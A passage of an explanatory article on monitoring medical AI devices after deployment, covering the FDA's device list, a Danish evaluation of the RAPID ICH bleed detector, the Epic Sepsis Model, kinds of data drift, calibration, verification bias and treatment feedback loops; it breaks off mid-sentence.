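# Monitoring Medical AI After Deployment: Developers, Hospitals and Independent Monitors

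## Why medical AI is monitored after deployment

An AI-enabled medical device is software or equipment that uses artificial intelligence (AI) for a medical purpose and falls under medical device law. Most of these devices analyse medical images. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence about most AI-enabled devices before companies may sell them. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how well a device performs on patients in the hospitals that use it. This is done because a device that did well in its tests can do worse in a particular hospital, or get worse over the years, without anybody noticing.

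The FDA's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list is incomplete. The FDA compiles it by searching public authorisation summaries for AI-related terms, according to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency regulates only some of the AI in health care as medical devices. The list also does not record how many hospitals use each product.

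### One device, from authorisation to daily use

RAPID ICH, made by the Californian company iSchemaView, is a program that searches CT scans of the head for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). The hospital's system sends each scan to the program automatically. If the program detects a suspected bleed, it returns the relevant images to the hospital's archive with the label "suspected hemorrhage". Otherwise, it returns nothing.

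The FDA classifies software that flags urgent scans in this way as triage and notification software. By the FDA's definition, it may bring a scan to a doctor's attention but may give no other information from its analysis. The classification rule in the Federal Register's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) adds that the software works alongside the usual reading of scans and does not replace it for any patient. So a radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not.

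Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In July 2025 the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 such clearances among the 1,247 devices then listed. In the figures from its clearance, version 1.0 of RAPID ICH flagged 89.9% of scans with a bleed and correctly left 94.3% of scans without one unflagged.

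In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) tested that version in a Danish emergency department. They took all the department's head scans from July to September 2021 and excluded 36 that were incomplete or badly degraded. Two senior neuroradiologists read the remaining 844 without seeing the program's results. Their reading served as the reference standard, meaning the best available answer for judging an AI output. They found a bleed on 63 scans. The program had flagged 55 of these and missed 8, and it had also flagged 203 scans with no bleed. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans missed 3 bleeds and raised 72 false alarms.

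### The basic measures of performance

The table applies both sets of figures to 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 75 have a bleed, roughly the Danish proportion.

| Out of 1,000 patients | At the clearance figures | At the Danish figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed, flagged | 67 | 65 |
| Bleed, missed | 8 | 10 |
| No bleed, flagged | 53 | 240 |
| No bleed, not flagged | 872 | 685 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. In the Danish column, this is 65 of 75, or 87% before rounding. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, which is 685 of 925, or 74%. A doctor who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is 65 of 305 in Denmark, or 21%, compared with about 56% at the clearance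 figures.

PPV depends on how common the condition is, which sensitivity and specificity by definition leave out:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Antulov and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of RAPID ICH used collections in which 52% of scans showed a bleed. At that prevalence, the sensitivity and specificity reported at clearance give a PPV of 94%. At a prevalence of 7.5%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a PPV of 56%. Only the remaining fall, from 56% to 21%, reflects poorer performance, almost entirely lower specificity.

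Many other systems give a score or a predicted risk instead of a yes or no, and evaluating them requires two more measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the system ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The Danish figure was 0.81, but because RAPID ICH only answers yes or no, this is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the predicted event occurs. For example, of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should turn out to have the condition. If a well-calibrated system suddenly halved every patient's predicted risk, its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but its calibration would be poor.

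The Danish sensitivity result is hard to judge because, with only 63 bleeds, its 95% confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 94.4% and includes the clearance figure. But the interval for specificity stops at 77.1%, far below the clearance figure of 94.3%. The study covered only one hospital and one scanner, and iSchemaView has since replaced the version tested. Bleed detectors usually do better in published studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled sensitivity of 90.7% and specificity of 95.8% for FDA-approved detectors. But the Danish hospital could not have worked out its own false alarm rate from a pooled average, so somebody had to measure it there.

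### What each party can see

Three parties can monitor a medical AI system after deployment. The developer, the company that makes the system and is legally responsible for it, can see the training data, the version history and complaints from all its customers. The operator, which is the hospital, clinic or service that uses the system, can see what later happened to the patient. An independent monitor, which is separate from both and has no stake in the results, can compare hospitals and rival products if others supply the data.

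In the Danish case, the operator's own radiologists reviewed the program's results. They could establish that it raised 203 false alarms, and on what kinds of scans, but not what in its training led to them, because companies do not fully disclose how they train commercial bleed detectors. iSchemaView knew how it had trained the program, but could not tell a false alarm in Esbjerg from a true one without the neuroradiologists' readings.

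### The argument for monitoring

The first reason for monitoring is that tests before release cover few patients and hospitals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public records of 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Fewer than half of the records gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. Only 127 gave the number of study sites, and the median was four. Aidoc, another maker of bleed detection software, got its clearance in 2018 with 198 scans from three sites, according to the consultancy Innolitics. Samples of that size can show that a product broadly works, but they include few patients of any unusual kind, and four hospitals cover little of the world's variety in scanners and working habits.

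Some faults are found after a device is cleared. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 950 cleared devices in which 6% were recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

Conditions in use differ from those in the tests, and they keep changing. *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Siontis, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in patients, clinical workflows, data and technical infrastructure as causes of declining accuracy, a process generally called drift. Patient age may have contributed to the false alarms in Denmark, where the median age was 67. Of the 203 false alarms, 129 came from thickened membranes around the brain or from calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the brain's fluid. The deposits become more common with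 age.

The software changes too. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* compared two prototypes of one bleed detector on the same 996 scans. The later prototype found 91 of the 103 bleeds, up from 80 with the earlier one, but false alarms doubled from 22 to 44. That may well be a good trade-off, but a hospital that installed the new version would need to know about it.

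These problems matter more because errors are often hard to notice. When RAPID ICH misses a bleed, it returns nothing, just as it does for a healthy brain. In Denmark, it did not flag 586 scans, and experts had to re-read them to find the 8 that showed a bleed.

Radiologists who read every scan would catch many individual errors, and Siontis and colleagues argue that physicians can spot subtle failures that automated monitoring misses. But a change in the error rate is harder to notice than a single error. At its clearance figures, the program would have produced about one flag a day in the Danish department, but it produced about three. A doctor working shifts could easily attribute the difference to a busy month. Radiologists also miss bleeds themselves. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, a study of 4,946 scans, specialists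 re-read those on which the software and the radiology report disagreed. This gave a total of 267 bleeds, of which the software had missed 33 and the reports 29. The total excludes any bleed that both missed.

A fault in an AI program can affect far more patients than a radiologist's blind spot, which is limited to one department, because the fault recurs wherever the same version is used on the same kind of scan. The product description for one of Aidoc's bleed detectors, hosted by the health data standards body HL7, lists its markets as the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Another program, the Epic Sepsis Model, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that more than half of US hospitals had it when an outside evaluation found that it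 missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. One evaluation cannot establish that the miss rate was as high everywhere, but the case shows that a product can spread widely before anyone publishes such a number.

Finally, some of the harm is permanent. Doctors treat many strokes with drugs that dissolve clots, but these drugs can make a bleed fatal, so doctors must rule one out first. With triage software, the danger is smaller if doctors keep to the intended purpose (the use, users and patients for which the regulator authorised the device), because a scan with a missed bleed stays in the ordinary queue and a radiologist finds the bleed later. Patients lose that protection if staff come to treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear. False alarms also do harm, because doctors who see four wrong flags for every right one may start ignoring them.

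Together, these points make a good case that somebody should check high-risk systems in use. They do not settle whether every device needs the same scrutiny, which is part of the dispute over cost. They also do not remove the need for testing before release. In April 2026, the FDA refused a request from the company Harrison.ai to exempt certain radiology AI from premarket review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of postmarket monitoring. The FDA's log, *CDRH New* (2026), lists a further notice on exempting such devices, dated September.

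### The comparison with medicines

Drugs have long been monitored after approval, a practice called pharmacovigilance, mainly because trials are too small to detect rare reactions reliably. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and companies for as long as the drug is on sale.

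The same reasoning applies to AI, but some differences make problems harder to detect. A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, while a program's accuracy can depend on the scanner that supplies its data, and its developer may update it. Doctors have reason to suspect a drug reaction when they know the patient has taken the drug. When a program misses a bleed, the bleed itself harms the patient, and nothing about the patient's condition would lead a doctor to suspect the software. AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because a hospital can store every input and output, whereas no such record exists of what a tablet did in the body.

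Drugs also reach the market with more evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that a new drug in the United States needs clinical trial evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from large randomised trials. The 510(k) route for medical devices does not require a new prospective trial if the developer can show that the device is equivalent to an earlier one.

### How much evidence there is on patients

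Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to count the existing evidence. They used the FDA's list and an American College of Radiology catalogue to identify all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a medical literature database, for each device's name together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also extracted trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries and used them to find any published results.

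Researchers could link 34 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results in the registry and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main endpoint was patient-centred, a category that covers death, serious illness and quality of life. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, and 3 measured process, such as workflow efficiency. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table classes four as retrospective.

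The count is best read as a measure of public, traceable evidence. It omits unpublished company studies, the review did not search systematically for unregistered ones, and some 510(k) summaries were inaccessible. Later trials are probably another gap, because a 510(k) summary dates from the time of clearance and a trial that began afterward would be counted only if the PubMed search found it. The review has no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI has less of this evidence than other device technology. A device without a trial may also work well, so the figure of three, which counts devices with such a study, does not measure how many devices help or harm patients.

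The shortage of studies looks real even if many were missed, and it matters because good accuracy does not guarantee a benefit. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a prospective study of radiologists who worked first without and then with an AI tool that detects brain bleeds. Their accuracy was 99.5% without the tool and 99.2% with it. Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147 minutes without it and 150 minutes with it.

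More trials would help, but a trial tests one version over one period. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that the version under study may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. The Danish evaluation had the same problem. Its scans date from the summer of 2021, but its results came out in January 2026, when RAPID ICH had already reached version 3.0.

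## How performance changes in use

The Danish researchers tested RAPID ICH on scans from one summer and found far more false alarms than expected from its clearance figures. A single test cannot show whether the program had become worse or had never suited that department. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) distinguish variation between sites from variation over time at one site in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. A hospital can find a poor fit by testing a system on its own patients before relying on it, but it has to test again later to find a decline.

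### Poor from the first day

The Epic Sepsis Model, probably the best-known failure in this field, seems to have been a poor fit from the start rather than to have declined. Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company, released it in 2018. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. The outside evaluation mentioned earlier was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021). They checked the scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

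The model's AUROC was only 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis (the PPV). The alerts caught 843 sepsis cases, or 33% of the total (the sensitivity). Even the correct alerts were often of little use, because doctors had given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the 843 cases.

The data begin in the year Epic's sepsis model was released, so its performance had little time to decline. Epic had reported much better figures, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Results also varied by hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of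 Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the model found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first had used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. The new version also lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13–26% for the new version and 7–14% for the old.

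The comparison may slightly overstate the new version's performance. Only its alerts reached doctors, and they may have prompted the orders for cultures and antibiotics that the study's definition of sepsis depended on. Still, the improvement appeared at every site. Epic reported that as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

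Differences between sites remained in the new version. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's.

Gaps like these are common. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to develop them and 0.64 on new data. About a third of that drop arose because the new patients were more alike, which made them harder to rank by risk. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* describes a test of three commercial lung nodule tools on 152 patients at a German university hospital. All three generally found the nodules, but they differed widely in how they classified them, and in some small subgroups the false negative rate was between 70% and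 100%.

### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians use a standard notation to classify changes in data. In this notation, x is what the system receives about a patient, such as a scan or a set of blood results, and y is whether the patient actually has the condition, such as a bleed. P(x) is how common each kind of input is, P(y) is how common the condition is, and P(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a particular input has the condition.

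In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. If a department starts to see older patients, for example, more scans will contain calcium deposits, which were behind many of the Danish false alarms, but a scan with deposits will be no more likely to show a bleed than before. Accuracy can still fall, because the system now receives more of the inputs it handles badly.

In label shift, the proportion of patients with a condition, P(y), changes, but patients with the condition look the same as before, and so do patients without it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flu, which is much more common in some seasons than in others.

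In concept drift, the probability of an outcome given the same input, P(y|x), changes. For example, a new guideline may redefine a disease so that a blood result once considered normal now counts as abnormal. Treatment can also cause concept drift, including treatment prompted by the system's own warnings.

### When only the prevalence changes

Label shift is the easiest of the three to work through. The table shows a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity applied to 1,000 patients at two levels of prevalence.

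| Out of 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Condition, missed | 10 | 2 |
| No condition, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| No condition, not flagged | 810 | 882 |
| PPV | 50% | about 16% |

The software is the same in both columns. At the lower prevalence it raises 116 alerts instead of 180, but five out of six are wrong.

The same change upsets systems that give a predicted risk. It is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

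correct new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies every patient's odds by about 0.18. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% now has a true risk of about 16%, and one with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of about 4%. The AUROC stays the same, but every prediction is too high. The formula also shows that the three categories overlap, because a change in prevalence alters P(y|x).

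The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate which of more than five million veterans will go into hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version of the score to data from 2016 to 2021 and counted the top tenth of scores as high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of high-risk veterans who did go into hospital or die, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. Over the same years, the share of all veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

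The fall in the event rate accounts for nearly all of the loss in PPV. The score flags a tenth of veterans every year, however many fall ill. At the original sensitivity of 48%, the lower event rate alone would have reduced the PPV to about 14.4%. The AUROC remained stable, although calibration worsened among the patients with the highest predicted risks. The loss still mattered in practice because the agency uses the high-risk group to track palliative care. Among flagged veterans who received a palliative care visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69% in two years.

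Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. The largest drop in PPV, from about 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90-day window for the 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had just begun to disrupt American hospitals.

### Good ranking, wrong risks

The classic study of calibration drift also used veterans' records. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models to predict which hospital patients would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years.

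The models still ranked patients about as well as before, with AUROCs of around 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. This was mainly because kidney injury became less common, falling from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. Overprediction grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the overprediction in all of them.

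Several things can change at once, as they did in heart surgery. EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, which is covariate shift. Mortality fell anyway, probably because better surgery and anaesthesia made a patient with the same characteristics more likely to survive, which is concept drift. By the end, EuroSCORE predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred, yet its AUROC showed no steady decline.

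### Scanners, records, updates and misuse

Hospitals also change the equipment that supplies the data, and a system can depend on that equipment more than its developer realises. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to guessing. The model had apparently learned which machines and orders went with fractures. A hospital that bought new scanners or reorganised its X-ray department could remove those clues.

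Sometimes a system stops working. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed for its own use. Weekly runs of one algorithm, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, fell to zero because somebody had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan and the routing software no longer recognised it. A change in technical architecture stopped a second algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Such failures are easy to spot if somebody counts the runs, but it is harder to notice when a system keeps running on incomplete data.

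Updates can improve or worsen performance. Epic's second sepsis model was clearly better than the first, but the later bleed detection prototype in the previous section found more bleeds and doubled the false alarms. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new data loses some of what it learned from the old, such as how to recognise a rare disease. An average over all patients could easily hide such a loss. When a product uses a language model, the change may come from that model's supplier.

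A system can also perform worse because people use it in ways the developer did not intend, for example by applying a model for adults to children. Some limits on use are less obvious. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its second sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores are too variable. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The study excluded these patients, so its AUROCs do not apply to them. Staff who took a low score for such a patient as reassurance would be relying on the model against Epic's advice. Misuse of this kind can also become more common over the years as clinicians come to rely on a system.

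### Studies that followed systems for years

Few researchers have tracked medical AI in routine use for long. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the software. The table compares their results before launch with those from the seventh month onwards. It includes the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, with high predicted risks too high and low ones too low.

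| System | AUROC before | AUROC later | Slope before | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from CT and MRI | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse. In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration slipped first. Over the first six months, their calibration slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86, while their AUROCs fell by only 0.01. The decline was linked much more strongly to missing or late input data than to changes in patient demographics. This is only a correlation, and outsiders would find it hard to check because the paper has a single author and does not identify the systems. But the pattern is plausible, because a risk model has less information to use when blood results arrive after it has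 made its prediction.

Other systems have held up well. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and had screened more than 600,000 patients. They drew random samples about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, taking in 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%, and overall performance was similar to that in earlier studies. However, several of the researchers worked for Google, which helped to develop the program. The team pooled the results from all the years, so the average could hide a gradual decline. They also left out images on which the three human graders could not agree, and the accuracy figures cover only photographs of adequate quality. The program rejected 21% of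 photographs as unreadable, compared with 13% for the graders.

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), most of them from the software company Dedalus, simulated the use of six models that predicted sepsis, delirium or kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained the models on older records and tested them on newer ones. All six models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. The researchers note that alerts from a sepsis model elsewhere more than doubled in that period and the hospital shut it down.

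Another simulation shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 on the 2016 and 2017 training data to an average of 0.875 over the next six years. But its average daily error in forecasting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022. The starting error was unrealistically low because it was measured on the training data, but AUROC alone would not have revealed the deterioration.

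### How common deterioration is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many medical AI systems get worse in use. The often-quoted figure of 91% comes from a study by Vela and colleagues. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that this was the share of 128 model-dataset combinations, from several fields, in which performance declined. It is not an estimate for medical products, and the article treats decline as a risk rather than a certainty.

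The long-run studies above suggest that predicted risks often become less accurate over time, while models' ability to rank patients by risk usually lasts longer. Calibration worsened in the kidney injury models, EuroSCORE, the veterans' score, all four of Kopanitsa's systems and the German models for two of three conditions. Of these, only Kopanitsa's systems showed a clear fall in AUROC, by 0.02 to 0.07. Most of this evidence comes from models that predict risk from patient records. There is much less evidence on image analysis, although most authorised devices analyse images.

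These studies are not a representative sample, and it is hard to say whether they overstate or understate how often performance deteriorates. A failure in a famous product attracts more attention than an uneventful year, and several of the studies cover the pandemic, when hospitals changed unusually fast. Both would make deterioration look more common than it is. But companies have little reason to publish bad results about their own products, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that when journals require an outside test, researchers may report a single favourable one.

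Changes in performance are rarely measured. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI for antibiotic resistance, found only one study that tracked drift as it happened, and performance in that study declined over 18 months. The hospitals that do measure tend to be large and well equipped, and they may maintain their systems better than others. Kopanitsa excluded systems that were retrained during the study, so those results describe what happens without maintenance. Long-run studies also leave out systems that hospitals abandon after a few bad months.

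## Establishing whether the AI was right

All the performance figures in the previous sections depend on knowing the correct answer for each patient, which researchers call the label. Routine care often does not provide one. The Danish study relied on two senior neuroradiologists for its labels, and few departments could repeat that every few months. Dolin and colleagues treat the shortage of labels as a central obstacle to monitoring.

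### Answers that come late or not at all

A brain bleed is visible on the scan, but a cancer may take years to appear. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* shows how much the share of cancers radiologists appear to catch depends on how long researchers wait. When researchers counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, radiologists had caught 93% of them. The figure fell to 73% at 24 months and 33% at 48 months. The radiologists' decisions were the same each time, but the longer periods added cancers that were probably invisible or not yet there at screening, and each of these counted as a miss.

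Three AI systems did about as well as the radiologists with 36 months of follow-up, but worse with shorter periods. Short follow-up probably favours radiologists because a woman they call back is diagnosed soon, while a cancer that only the AI noticed is diagnosed later. A fair comparison may therefore take years.

Other results are never confirmed, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient who seems healthy. If the AI's result influences who gets the definitive test, accuracy measured only on the tested patients is distorted, a problem called verification bias. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer and that an AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Doctors biopsy all 180 patients it flags and one in ten of the others.

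| | All 1,000 patients | Biopsied patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 91 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| PPV | 50% | 50% |

The PPV is correct because every flagged patient had a biopsy. Counting each biopsied patient without a flag ten times would recover the other two figures only if doctors had picked those patients at random, but in practice they pick the ones who worry them.

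In a recent study, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, the AI identified all 48 cancers that surgery confirmed, but surgical tissue was available for only 73 of the 1,009 nodules. The paper limits its claim of 100% sensitivity to those 73. Because the AI was meant to reduce biopsies, the nodules that mattered most for safety were the ones it rated low-risk, and most of those were never operated on.

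Verification bias can also make an AI look worse than it is. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, 46% of patients had no biopsy, and the biopsies targeted only lesions that radiologists had identified. If the AI found a cancer the radiologists had missed, the study could easily have counted it as a false alarm.

Cancer registries help because they record later diagnoses even if another hospital made them. But *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had linked women with a negative screen to a registry.

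### The clinician's report as the answer

The easiest label to obtain for a scan is the radiologist's report, which the hospital already has. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* evaluated an AI tool against labels that software extracted from such reports. Reports can miss fractures, so the researchers looked more closely at 11 cases in which the AI flagged a fracture that the report did not mention and the patient also had a chest CT. They chose these cases partly for their clinical relevance, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often the reports were wrong.

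A larger problem is that the AI may influence the report. Triage software flags a scan before the radiologist writes the report. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow may call it a bleed because of the flag, or dismiss it because there was none. Either way, the report agrees with the AI, so comparing them counts the AI as right. The Danish neuroradiologists avoided this by reading the scans without seeing the program's results.

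Sometimes the AI and the reference standard rely on some of the same information. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* gives the example of a molecular test that is an input to the model and also helps define which nodules count as benign. The review suggests having blinded judges combine several kinds of evidence, including long-term follow-up, under rules set in advance.

### Successful predictions that look wrong

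Systems that predict future events have a further difficulty, because doctors try to prevent the event. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours:

1. The model gives a patient a high risk.
2. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and hydrocortisone.
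3. The treatment works, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall.
4. The record now contains a high predicted risk and no event, exactly as it would after a false alarm.

Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without its warnings, 50 of those 100 would develop low blood pressure, as would 10 of the other 900, so the true PPV is 50% and the true sensitivity is 83%. If treatment prevents 30 of the 50 events, the hospital sees only 20 events among the flagged patients, and the PPV appears to be 20% and the sensitivity 67%. A more effective treatment would lower both figures further.

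In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how treating flagged patients affects a model's measured accuracy. They used a published model with an AUROC of 0.86, kept its predictions fixed, and assumed that doctors treated a growing share of the flagged patients with increasing success. At the extreme, the apparent AUROC fell to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the patients with the highest predicted risks had become the least likely to suffer the event. Few real treatments work that well, but a much smaller fall could still lead a hospital to switch off a useful model.

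The reverse error is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that stops giving palliative radiotherapy to cancer patients with a short predicted survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy. Without it they die sooner, as predicted, and the model still ranks patients well. A stable AUROC therefore does not show that a model is harmless.

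Retraining can make this worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that refuses a form of life support to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts 9% for a certain kind of patient, those patients die, and after retraining the model predicts 0%. IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which retraining a model after use could degrade it further.

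None of this applies in the same way to a bleed detector, because treating a patient does not change whether the original scan showed a bleed.

### Monitoring despite the feedback

The most direct remedy is to withhold some of the AI's outputs at random and see what happens to those patients. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested this in simulations with models that advise doctors against ordering blood tests with predictable results. When doctors follow the advice, nobody learns what the test would have shown. The remaining tests are the hard cases, so the models' AUROC looked up to 20% lower than it was. Withholding a random 5% of alerts and counting each of the resulting tests 20 times recovered the true AUROC.

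This remedy requires few assumptions, but withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise. It also works only where withholding alerts is acceptable. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, but a missing sepsis warning could lead to a death. Ansari and colleagues point out that the ethical objection grows as a tool becomes part of standard care.

Another option is to look only at patients who did not receive the treatment, because it has not altered their outcomes. Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, has worked on this with FDA scientists. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the model's overall error rate or AUROC among them is misleading. The researchers instead compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk.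 If the share who have the event changes over time, the model has probably drifted.

The method is valid under either of two assumptions:

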